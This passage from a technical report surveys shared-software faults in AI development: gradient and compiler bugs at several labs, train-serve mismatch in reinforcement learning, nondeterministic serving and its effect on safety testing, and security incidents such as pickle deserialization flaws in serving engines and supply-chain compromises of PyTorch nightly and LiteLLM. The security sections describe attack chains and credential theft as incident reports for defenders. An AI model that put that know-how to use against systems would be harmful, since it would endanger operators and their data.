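With the software repaired, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning scored 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with the 53.2 reported for the best mixed method. With Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding scores were 43.7 and 21.5 on a different set of tests. Earlier researchers had given Llama a simplified prompt because it seemed unable to follow the full one. After correct fine-tuning, it followed the full prompt without difficulty. Limozin and colleagues suggest that the earlier researchers mistook a symptom of poor training for a limitation of the model.

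This bug comes closest to meeting all five conditions. Separate groups used the same faulty code, their tests missed the bug, their settings triggered it, and it weakened results they published. The harm was large enough to reverse some of their conclusions. But these were academic comparisons using small models, and no commercial lab has reported releasing a model trained with this bug. DeepSpeed has since accepted a fix from Limozin and colleagues.

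DeepSpeed fixed a related error in 2026. *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* explains that the chips averaged their gradients before the software had added those from the last micro-batch, and each chip then added its own gradient from that micro-batch. Under ZeRO, each chip updates only its own share of the weights, so every weight received the last micro-batch's gradient from only one chip.

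With two chips, the bug kept an eighth of the batch from influencing a given weight when there were four micro-batches, and a thirty-second when there were 16. The developers tested both arrangements on a 64-million-parameter model for ten steps, using the same data in the same order. The final losses were 6.999 and 6.896, a gap of 0.103, and at one step the gradient norm was 17.0 in one run and 1.35 in the other. After the bug was fixed, the losses differed by only 0.0002.

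The fault occurred only when weights were in the 16-bit bf16 format, gradients were accumulated in 32 bits, ZeRO stage 1 was in use, and the immediate_grad_update option was off. DeepSpeed's other ZeRO optimizers were unaffected. Developers confirmed the fault in versions 0.18.6 to 0.18.10, so a team that pinned one of these would still have it. Many labs could have installed the faulty code, but probably far fewer used the settings that triggered the error. No lab has reported that the fault damaged a finished model.

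### The torch.sum bug in GPT-4.5

During the GPT-4.5 run, OpenAI's engineers faced several unexplained problems with different symptoms and voted on the likely cause. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, notes on the recorded 2025 conversation about the run, quotes one of them as saying that the right answer, the bug in PyTorch's summation function, got the fewest votes. After an engineer found and fixed the faulty line, all these problems disappeared.

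According to quotations that Lockwood collected, the bug crashed the run only once every hundred or thousand steps, which staff called "very easy to dismiss". OpenAI had done several very large trial runs beforehand and had built systems to tell hardware faults from software bugs, but these hadn't prevented the problem. An engineer found the bug by reading through the code and noticing a path that most users would probably never reach.

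Few of PyTorch's many users run jobs large enough to encounter such a rare bug. Suppose a bug has a one in ten million chance of occurring on any chip at any step. A run on 10,000 chips would hit it about once every 1,000 steps. On eight chips, it would occur about once every 1.25 million steps, and the user would probably blame a faulty chip. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), an anonymous summary of the recording, adds that the bug depended on rare patterns in the data and made the program access memory it shouldn't. If so, another lab with equally large runs might still have avoided it because its data was different.

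There is no public evidence that the torch.sum bug caused the same trouble at other labs or made GPT-4.5 less capable. Crashes revealed the bug, and OpenAI fixed it during training. Public accounts don't identify the affected PyTorch versions, so outsiders can't check which other labs might have had the bug.

### The XLA bug in Claude

The latent XLA bug that affected Claude in 2025 reached users. Serving software often chooses a model's next token from only the few most likely candidates, which it finds with an operation called top-k. Finding them exactly can be slow on Google's TPUs, so engineers sometimes use an approximate version that may occasionally miss one. XLA sometimes produced faulty code for this approximate version. If that code drops the best candidate, the model outputs a less suitable token even though its weights are correct.

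Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how a change to the way Claude selected tokens, made in late August 2025, exposed the compiler bug. Anthropic withdrew the change from Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It withdrew it from Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints fitted the same pattern. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to exact top-k and worked with the XLA team on a compiler fix.

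Anthropic said, in a passage that Willison quotes, that its evaluations missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that might have revealed the cause. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. He noted that the published test for the compiler bug printed its results instead of checking them automatically.

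Google was the lab most likely to have the same problem, because it develops XLA and has used JAX for Gemini. But using the compiler was not enough to trigger the bug, since Anthropic's models had run without this problem until its engineers changed the code for choosing tokens. Neither Google nor any other TPU user has publicly reported degraded answers from this bug. InfoQ quotes sympathetic comments by engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about how hard it is to serve large models, but neither mentions having had the same bug.

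The damage was also easier to undo than damage from a training error. Anthropic could restore the old behaviour by withdrawing the new code, since the model's weights had not changed. A lab that discovers a serious gradient error after training may have to repeat part of the run.

### Evidence that one bug hit several labs

| Fault | Who is known to have met it | Did it affect finished or deployed models? | Known effect |
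|---|---|---|---|
| Average of averages | the Allen Institute and many fine-tuning users | almost certainly | under one point in Limozin and colleagues' tests; 1–3% according to Daniel Han |
| DeepSpeed using only the first micro-batch | academic groups | yes, in published research | about five points |
| DeepSpeed mishandling the last micro-batch | the developers who reported it | unknown | a loss gap of 0.103 in a ten-step test |
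| torch.sum | OpenAI | no known effect on the finished model | rare crashes during training |
| XLA top-k | Anthropic | yes, in deployment | worse answers from Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models |

A single bug has clearly affected several organisations at once when they fine-tuned models with public libraries. These organisations often use the software as released, with similar settings, and may not have a second library for comparison. No software bug is documented to have damaged finished models at two of the largest labs. OpenAI and Anthropic each encountered a fault in widely shared code, but neither fault is known to have affected another lab.

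The lack of reports is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because labs rarely publish their software faults. The torch.sum bug became public when OpenAI staff reminisced about a training run in a conversation. Anthropic said its postmortem included more technical detail than it usually shares. A lab might not notice a small loss of quality, and if it did notice and fix one, it would have little reason to announce it.

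Large labs also probably have fewer joint failures than their shared software suggests, because they write many of their own kernels, update at different times and train on different data. The averaging error would have done little harm to pretraining even if every lab had copied the same line. Rare bugs such as the one in torch.sum may need a particular combination of scale, data and code path. But a fault in a common operation could meet all five conditions if it ran at almost every step, changed results only slightly and did not depend on unusual settings.

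Anthropic's postmortem illustrates why beta is likely to be lower than the proportion of faults that come from shared code. Only one of the three faults that degraded Claude that summer came from a shared compiler, and it would count toward beta only if it had also harmed another lab's models. The other two were a configuration mistake on Anthropic's servers and a routing error, which affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Three faults are far too few to estimate beta.

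## Why the same model behaves differently in training and serving software

A training library and a serving engine can load the same weights, contain no bugs and still give the same token different probabilities. The training library receives a finished passage and processes all its tokens together. The serving engine generates the passage one token at a time, while serving many users at once and staying within its memory limit. The two programs therefore group their additions differently, and rounding makes the results differ slightly.

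### How vLLM stores past tokens and schedules requests

vLLM's KV cache holds the keys and values of every earlier token in a conversation, and it grows quickly. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 80 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, that is 80 × 16 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte per token. A conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up 2.6 GB.

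Earlier engines reserved a continuous block of memory for the longest answer a request might produce. If an engine reserved space for 2,048 tokens and the conversation ended after 300, 85% of that space stayed empty. Kwon, Li and colleagues, who introduced vLLM's PagedAttention in 2023, found that as little as 20% of the cache memory in existing systems held actual tokens.

PagedAttention adapts paging from operating systems. It divides the cache into pages, typically of 16 tokens, and gives a request a new page only when its last one is full. The 300-token conversation needs 19 pages, with only four token slots unused. Each request has a table listing the locations of its pages in order. Two requests that begin with the same instructions can share the pages for that part.

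With the memory this saves, vLLM can run more requests together, and continuous batching changes the group at every step. Suppose three requests need 2, 5 and 9 more tokens. After two steps, the first finishes and a waiting request takes its place. If the new request has a 500-token prompt, vLLM can process the prompt in the same step as the next tokens of the other two requests, so the matrix kernels receive 502 rows of numbers instead of three. When traffic is low, a request may run alone, with one row per step.

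### Why other people's requests can change an answer

In exact arithmetic, the other rows in a batch don't affect a row's result, because matrix multiplication treats each row separately. On a GPU, they can change it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) showed that threads finishing in an unpredictable order, which many engineers used to blame, are not the main cause of these differences. The kernels in a typical forward pass return identical results for identical input, and a test that repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times found no difference.

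Thinking Machines found that the result of multiplying a row by a large matrix changed with the size of the batch. When they multiplied the row alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, the answers for that row differed by up to 1,669. Each answer was a sum of 4,096 products, which could each be as large as a million.

The results differ because of how kernels divide the work. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute complete sums by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts. If one core adds 2,048, 1, 1 and 1 from left to right in fp16, rounding removes every 1 and leaves 2,048. If two cores take half each, the first gets 2,048 and the second gets 2, for a total of 2,050. With 32-bit running totals, the differences are much smaller.

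A tiny numerical difference can change the text when two tokens are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, which makes the engine always choose the most likely token. The answers included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Each token depends on the earlier ones, so answers rarely become identical again after they differ.

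The remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, which adds the numbers for a given row in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For attention, this means fixing the size of each piece of the cache rather than the number of pieces. An ordinary kernel that needs four cores for 1,000 cached tokens might give each core 250, but split them differently when the server is busier. A batch-invariant kernel always splits them into pieces of 256, 256, 256 and 232. When every kernel was batch-invariant, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

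The batch-invariant kernels were slower. On one GPU, standard vLLM took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with Qwen3-8B. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42. Thinking Machines had not put much work into speed, and its matrix multiplication was only about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

### Train-serve mismatch

A serving engine that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may still compute different probabilities than the training library does from the same weights. This difference is called train-serve mismatch. It has little effect on pretraining, which does not use a serving engine, but it matters in reinforcement learning. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) explains that modern systems generate answers separately from the training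 update. An engine such as vLLM writes the answers, known as rollouts, because it is fast. A library such as Megatron-LM then recomputes the probability of each token and changes the weights to make well-rewarded answers more likely.

The simplest algorithms assume that the model being trained wrote the answers. The ratio of the training library's probability to the serving engine's should then be exactly 1 for every token. If the training library gives a token a probability of 0.5005 and the engine gives it 0.5, the ratio is 1.001, an error of 0.1%. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so these errors compound.

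| Tokens in the answer | Error per token | Ratio if all errors point the same way | Typical ratio if their directions are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.7 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | about 22,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 21,000 | 1.4 |

Rounding errors partly cancel, so the last column is closer to what happens when both programs are correct. A consistent difference, such as a missing step in one program, can shift the probabilities of many tokens in the same direction. Most algorithms correct each token separately, which avoids the most severe compounding.

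Other faults can look like train-serve mismatch. The ratio is meaningless if the two programs split the same text into different tokens. It is also wrong if the engine reports the wrong quantity. For example, if a temperature of 0.5 raises a token's probability from 80% to 94%, an engine that samples with 94% but reports 80% introduces an error of about 15%, far more than rounding usually does.

### Training runs that collapsed

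Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. In a run without correction for the mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through, around step 318, when the loss jumped. A second run that corrected each token's ratio trained smoothly, as did a third in which the training and serving software gave bitwise identical results.

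The researchers tracked the mismatch with KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It was zero throughout the third run and stayed around 0.001 in the second, with occasional spikes. In the first run it rose sharply at about the time the reward fell. That timing does not show which caused the other, but removing the mismatch in the third run prevented the collapse, which is strong evidence that the mismatch caused it.

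ByteDance found a similar pattern with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to a few experts. The documentation for VeXact, the company's system for exact alignment, describes training the model with answers from vLLM. After about 300 steps, the divergence exploded, the gradients grew out of control and training collapsed. When VeXact generated the answers instead, the divergence stayed at zero and training was stable.

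A run can also fail much sooner. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) reports an experiment by Fireworks, a company that hosts and trains models, with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The divergence was about 0.013, which would mean a typical difference of about 16% per token if the errors followed a bell curve. The training method discarded the roughly 45% of tokens whose ratios were too far from 1, and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with bitwise identical software discarded no tokens and remained stable.

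These organisations develop or sell the software that fixes the problem, so they have a reason to publish dramatic failures. But they used different models and got the same result when they removed the mismatch. Some uncorrected runs may not collapse. In a shorter experiment by vLLM (2025), training Qwen3 1.7B with different training and serving kernels lowered the reward but did not cause a collapse in 100 steps.

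### Correcting the ratio

The easiest remedy is importance sampling, a standard statistical correction that changes how much each token counts in training without changing either program. Suppose the training library gives a token a probability of 10% and the engine gives it 12%. In 100 answers, the token appears about 12 times instead of 10. Multiplying its effect by 10/12 each time restores the right total.

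Importance sampling weights each token by its probability in the training library divided by its probability in the serving engine. This becomes unstable when the engine's probability is much lower. If the engine gives a token a probability of 0.1% and the training library gives it 2%, the weight is 20, so a single appearance can dominate an update. In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling, which caps the weight. A cap of 2 makes the update steadier, but the token then has only a tenth of the influence it should have. Several reinforcement learning libraries, including verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, soon adopted the method.

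The correction also makes deliberately less accurate engines usable. In FlashRL, Liu, Yao and colleagues generated answers with a quantized model, which is faster but increases the mismatch. With truncated importance sampling, training performed as well as it did with answers from a 16-bit model and the same correction. It performed better than training with 16-bit answers and no correction, so the correction mattered more than the engine's precision.

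However, truncation can't fix every training run. According to vLLM, ByteDance's study found that such corrections are sensitive to calibration, and that the mismatch can distort the training signal before it shows up in the usual measure of divergence. An engineer who waits for that measure to change may already have applied many bad updates.

### Using a finer number format

The slides *LLM Training Rollout Mismatch* suggest a simple way to reduce the mismatch itself, which is to replace bf16, the usual 16-bit format, with fp16. Both take the same memory, but fp16 has 11 significant binary digits and bf16 only 8, so fp16's rounding errors are an eighth as large. Between 2,048 and 4,096, for example, adjacent numbers are 16 apart in bf16 and 2 apart in fp16.

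In exchange, fp16 covers a much smaller range. Its largest number is 65,504, whereas bf16 goes up to about 3 × 10³⁸. Very small gradients turn into zero in fp16, so engineers who train in it usually multiply the loss by a large number first and divide the gradients by it afterwards. The slides also mention doing the engine's arithmetic in 32 bits, which reduces rounding further but takes more computation.

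### Replaying the choice of experts

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to mismatches between training and serving software because small numerical differences can change which experts process a token. If two experts score 0.5001 and 0.5000 for the last place, a rounding difference can send the token to the other expert, which has entirely different weights. If the training and serving software choose different experts for 1% of tokens at each layer, and these differences are independent across layers, about 38% of tokens will take a different path somewhere in a 48-layer model.

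Rollout Routing Replay, a method from Ma, Zhang and colleagues, removes these disagreements. The engine records which experts it used for each token, and the training library uses the same ones. It still computes how much each expert contributes, so the model can still learn which experts to use.

Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, which makes 384 choices per token. At one byte per choice, recording the choices for an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 3.8 MB. The software also has to carry these records through every stage. verl's *Adding DeepSeek V4 support* (2026) describes replaying them both when the training library recomputes the probabilities and when it updates the weights.

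Chang and colleagues list this method, together with large batches, among the details that made reinforcement learning stable for Amazon's Rufus-Air, but they don't present this as the result of a controlled comparison. Replay doesn't remove smaller differences, because two programs that use the same experts may still round their outputs differently.

### Separating rounding from real faults

Some of what engineers call mismatch comes from a mistake in one of the programs, and weighting the tokens differently can hide it. When developers at ServiceNow moved their reinforcement learning system from the first version of vLLM's core to the second, training no longer behaved as before. *vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) lists four things they had to fix:

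- the engine had to report probabilities that included the effects of sampling settings
- some default settings differed in the new version
- the way new weights reached the engine while it was still writing answers needed correction
- the model's final layer, which scores the vocabulary, had to run in 32 bits

After these repairs, the new engine matched the old one without any change to the training algorithm.

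*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes a systematic way to find such faults. The team compared the outputs of vLLM and a Megatron-based library layer by layer on Huawei's Ascend chips. Where the outputs diverged, the team gave both versions of the operation the same input. If the outputs still differed, the two programs implemented the operation differently, but if they matched, the difference had come from an earlier layer and grown. Using 16 test sequences, the team found two discrepancies in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The programs limited large values differently in an activation function, and they stored a correction used in choosing experts at different precisions.

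Teams have to repeat this work for each combination of model, software and chip. To support the same model on AMD chips, LMSYS's *Bringing DeepSeek-V4 Flash RL Training to AMD Instinct MI355X GPUs with Miles* (2026) aligned SGLang with Megatron and accepted a small, bounded difference between their probabilities.

### The falling cost of identical results

The most thorough remedy is to make both programs produce identical results, bit for bit. In November 2025, the vLLM and torchtitan teams did this for Qwen3 1.7B by using matching kernels in both programs. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that this made training 2.4 times slower. The engineers also had to maintain two aligned copies of the model's code. IsoExec, from August 2026, addresses this duplication by having the training library and the serving engine share one way of executing the model.

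In October 2026, Yan Bai of NVIDIA and Ao Shen of Inferact published *Finish RL Training Faster* on vLLM's blog. They obtained bitwise identical probabilities for every sampled token from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the engine generated answers only 8.7% more slowly. They also aligned a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that stores numbers in a 4-bit format, and released instructions that let a coding agent align new models.

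| Date | Model | Cost of identical results |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-8B | answering took 62% longer with the improved attention kernel |
| November 2025 | Qwen3 1.7B | training 2.4 times slower |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8.7% lower generation speed |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | generation step within 10% of the fast version |

The table shows only a rough trend, because the first row concerns identical answers from one engine, the other rows concern agreement between training and serving, and the models and measurements also differ. Matching also becomes harder when training and serving split the model across different numbers of chips, because each split groups the additions differently. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) addresses this case with a system called Unimatch.

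Training and serving software can produce identical results without the whole training run being repeatable. verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* describes a stricter mode in which two runs with the same settings match exactly. This mode typically reduces throughput by 10–30%, and the developers recommend it for debugging but not for production.

Even with perfectly matched kernels, a gap remains when training is asynchronous, meaning that the engine keeps generating answers while the training library updates the weights. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a survey of 16 reinforcement learning libraries, describes the delays this avoids, in which the training library waits for the last answer in a batch to finish. But an answer generated with version 100 of the weights may not reach the training library until the weights are at version 108. The ratio then differs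 from 1 because the weights have changed, and importance sampling is designed to correct for this difference.

*Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap caused by weight changes and the gap caused by kernel differences need different treatment. Weight changes shift the probabilities smoothly, and importance sampling handles them well. Kernel differences fluctuate and persist despite the correction. With aligned kernels and no cap on the importance weights, the method trained stably for 20,000 updates. It also trained a model to use tools from answers that were 64 model versions old, and completed training steps 2.4 times as fast as the synchronous version.

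Thinking Machines achieved a smooth run with importance sampling alone, which seems to conflict with this, but that run used a smaller model and nothing as demanding as 64 versions of delay. A correction may be enough for short runs on modest models, while long asynchronous runs benefit from exact agreement. Exact agreement now reduces generation speed by about 10%, a small loss compared with restarting a large run that has collapsed.

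### One set of weights on several services

When a lab publishes a model's weights, many companies can offer it, each with its own engine, chips and settings. Some quantize the weights to save money. Others may use different sampling defaults or make mistakes when adding support for a new architecture.

Llama 4 is a well-known example. After Meta released it in April 2025, users complained of disappointing results. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, said that quality varied between services and that public implementations would need several days to stabilize. Unsloth's documentation describes two errors in how software normalized queries and keys, a step that keeps attention scores at a reasonable size. Some programs used a constant of 10⁻⁶ instead of the 10⁻⁵ specified in the model's configuration. vLLM also wrongly shared the normalization across all attention heads.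 Fixing this second error raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 68.58% to 71.53%.

Developers compete over single points on this benchmark, so a three-point difference is large, and anyone who tested Llama 4 in the first few days may have underestimated it. But software errors don't explain all the criticism of the model. Some critics objected that Meta had used a different, experimental version on a public leaderboard.

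Moonshot responded to similar complaints about Kimi K2 by testing the companies that hosted it. Its vendor verifier, released in September 2025, sends the same requests to Moonshot's own service and to theirs. It compares how often the model calls a tool and whether the calls follow the required format. Some services' results closely matched Moonshot's, while others produced many invalid calls.

The vLLM project investigated why tool calls failed when vLLM served Kimi K2 and found three causes outside the model's arithmetic. The engine left out the marker for the start of the model's turn, it turned empty messages into stray text, and its parser rejected some calls because of the labels the model had given them. After the fixes, the number of successful tool calls more than quadrupled. The weights did not change, and comparing kernels would not have revealed these faults.

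### Carrying safety tests from one engine to another

A safety test measures a model together with the software that runs it. If a developer tests a model on one engine and a customer uses another, the result may not carry over. How much of it carries over depends on how the engines differ.

Rounding probably has little effect on the share of harmful answers over thousands of prompts, because it can push a particular answer either way. It matters more for individual prompts. Suppose that at a temperature of zero, which turns off random sampling, changes in batch size lead a model to give a harmful answer to a certain prompt 2% of the time. A tester who tries the prompt once will miss this 98% of the time, and one who tries it 100 times will still miss it 13% of the time. So even at a temperature of zero, a single safe answer doesn't prove that the model will always respond safely.

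Implementation errors can change a model's average behavior. A service that formats conversations wrongly might leave out the instructions on what to refuse, or break the tool calls through which the model could do harm. Broken tool calls would make the model look safer than it is if a tester mistook a failed attempt for a refusal. Errors can also be confined to one kind of chip, as the XLA bug that affected Claude was. Developers rarely publish results from the same safety test on several engines, so there is little public evidence of how often such differences change the results.

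Repeating a whole test on every engine takes a lot of computation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2%, at the usual significance level, a tester needs about 2,300 answers from each engine. A first check that takes less computation is to give two engines the same finished answers and compare the probabilities they assign to each token. A large gap would show that the engines are running the model differently and that the test needs repeating. A small gap is less conclusive, because this check would miss the formatting and parsing errors that affected Kimi K2. Testers have to send ordinary requests through the service customers will use to catch those errors.

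## Security flaws and tampered releases

Shared software exposes the people who run it to two kinds of attack. In the first, an attacker exploits a vulnerability, which is a mistake in the code, for example to run programs on someone else's server. In the second, a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with a release of trusted software, and users install the malicious code themselves.

Security flaws and tampered releases spread differently. Suppose 1,000 companies each update a library once every 30 days, at evenly staggered times. Ten days after the maintainers fix a vulnerability, about 667 companies still have it. If an attacker publishes a tampered release that stays online for two hours, about three of the 1,000 install it. A company whose build system installs the newest version every hour gets the fix almost at once, but it is also certain to install the tampered release.

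### One unsafe pattern in six serving projects

When a model is split across several machines, the programs on those machines have to exchange messages. Many serving projects send these messages with a library called ZeroMQ and pack them in pickle, a Python format for storing objects. Unpacking a pickle can run code that the sender put inside it. This is acceptable between trusted programs, but an attacker can take control of a server that unpacks messages from anyone who can connect to it.

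*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025), a report from the security company Oligo, describes finding this mistake in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then, in nearly identical form, in other projects.

| Project | Developer | State of the repair in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | replaced pickle with a safe format in October 2024 |
| vLLM | vLLM project | made a new engine without the flaw the default in May 2025 |
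| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | added a check on where messages come from in May 2025 |
| Max | Modular | replaced pickle with a safe format in June 2025 |
| SGLang | SGLang project | incomplete |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft researchers | none |

Copying between projects explains some of these flaws. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Lumelsky blames copying for the whole chain of flaws, but gives no such evidence for Meta's or NVIDIA's code. Those developers may have made the mistake independently, because ZeroMQ's Python library has a convenient function that unpacks pickles automatically, and its documentation contains little warning of the danger.

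When vLLM's maintainers fixed the mistake by changing their engine, the file SGLang had copied still contained it. vLLM's own users also had a reason to delay the update, because moving to the new engine could change how a model behaved. ServiceNow's developers found this in their reinforcement learning system.

An attacker also has to be able to reach the server. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working model servers. But ZeroMQ has many other uses, so the total is a poor measure of how many AI companies were at risk. Lumelsky points to SGLang's many adopters, but a company can run the engine on a closed internal network. Oligo, which sells a product that detects such attacks, demonstrated the flaw on TensorRT-LLM and Max but reported no real victims.

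### The LMCache flaw of October 2026

The same mistake turned up in two more programs after Oligo's report. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026), an April 2026 entry in a public vulnerability database, records it in KTransformers, another program for running models. In August it turned up in the serving engine LMDeploy. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail*, the US government's record of that flaw, LMDeploy checked each message's type only after unpacking it. Neither record shows whether the developers had copied the code from another project.

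LMCache, an add-on that stores KV caches and shares them between servers, had the same kind of flaw. The *Lmcache* page on vuln.today, which tracks the project's vulnerabilities, published it on 7 October 2026 with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. An attacker who could reach the server could run any code on it without a password. LMCache's official container images run with full administrator rights, which makes a successful attack worse. By default, though, the vulnerable component accepts connections only from the same machine, so the flaw mainly threatens operators who have opened that component to a network to use several machines.

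LMCache's maintainers appear to have patched this flaw, since vuln.today labels it as patched, but the page does not list the fixed version. Four other LMCache flaws from the same day have no such label and affect versions up to 0.5.5. One of them also lets an outsider run code, so an operator who fixed only the pickle flaw could still be open to attack.

Operators may have very little time to react. Vulners' *LMDeploy CVE-2026-33626 Flaw Exploited Within 13 Hours of Disclosure* reports that attackers began using a different LMDeploy flaw on the day it became public. Vuln.today had found no public attack code for the LMCache pickle flaw when it published its entry.

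### The PyTorch nightly builds of December 2022

An early supply-chain compromise in this field involved PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions. These builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers distributed from their own download site. In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. Python's installer, pip, gave precedence to the copy on PyPI.

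People who installed PyTorch's nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December received a malicious package. It collected information about the computer and copied files from the user's home directory, including SSH keys, which give access to other servers. The attacker did not need to break into PyTorch's systems or change its code. PyTorch's stable releases did not use the package, so most users were not at risk. PyTorch's developers renamed their own package and reserved the new name on PyPI.

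### LiteLLM in March 2026

Attackers tampered with LiteLLM twice in 2026. LiteLLM connects applications to models that run elsewhere and is not itself a serving engine. According to its documentation, developers can use it to call more than 100 models in a single format. Computers that run LiteLLM often hold access keys for several AI companies' services, which makes these computers attractive to thieves.

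The attackers got in through a security tool. LiteLLM's build system, which tests the code and publishes releases, used a scanner called Trivy to look for vulnerabilities. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give three causes of the March incident:

- the build system did not pin Trivy, so it ran a compromised version
- every step of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could read information meant for other steps
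- that environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases

The attackers used the stolen passwords to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so a user who read it would have seen nothing wrong. Both versions searched for passwords, cloud keys and SSH keys and sent them to the attackers. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware could run even if the user never opened LiteLLM. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the Trivy compromise also led to malicious releases of another package, telnyx.

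FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company first reported the malware to PyPI. Someone then used the owner's account to close the public warning on GitHub, and hundreds of bots flooded the warning with spam.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the two versions went online on 24 March at 10:39 UTC and that PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM still advised anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 to check their systems. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* mentions a Google investigation that put the window at more than six hours.

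The people at risk had installed LiteLLM without pinning a version, or had installed another package that depended on LiteLLM without pinning it. Some may not have known that they used LiteLLM. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because its developers had pinned the versions inside it.

*LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Amazon's cloud service AWS. SOCRadar, another security company, gives a similar figure of more than 2,500 organisations. Both figures count exposed organisations and do not show that attackers entered each company's systems. SOCRadar also points out that a stolen password works until its owner changes it, so removing the release from PyPI did not end the danger.

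### LiteLLM in October 2026

The second attack began with a mistake in May. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, reconstruct it from the company's records:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal system for coding agents. Staff soon noticed and removed the file, but never cancelled the key.
2. On 10 October, more than four months later, an attacker used the key to enter that system. There the attacker found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, which gave control of all the company's code.
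3. The attacker used the build system to steal more tokens, including those of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to make the release system fetch its package from a malicious source, but could not get the change approved. The owner's token made it possible to switch off the restriction and push the change through.
5. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one token and approved it with another.

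Approving a release normally required a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes more often. Jensen and Wang add that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

LiteLLM version 1.107.0 stole passwords and installed remote-access tools. It appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, and LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI stopped distributing it at 13:23, but the Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people who could remove them. Docker users, who had been unaffected in March, were at risk this time. Markovic lists "latest" and "main-stable" among the tags that pointed to the malicious image. Enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were not affected.

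The length of each window matters most to companies that rebuild their software automatically. The table shows the share of daily builds that would have picked up the malicious version if each ran at a random time and installed the newest release.

| Release | Time available | Share of daily builds |
|---|---|---|
| March, until PyPI blocked it | about 40 minutes | 3% |
| March, until 16:00 UTC | 5 hours 21 minutes | 22% |
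| October, PyPI | 1 hour 44 minutes | 7% |
| October, Docker | 2 hours 34 minutes | 11% |

### What the defences would have stopped

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes separate environments for scanning and testing, a separate repository for releases, and temporary passwords in place of permanent ones. These changes dealt with the causes of the first attack, since a compromised scanner would have had no publishing passwords to steal. The changes did not stop the second attacker, who controlled an account that could change the release system.

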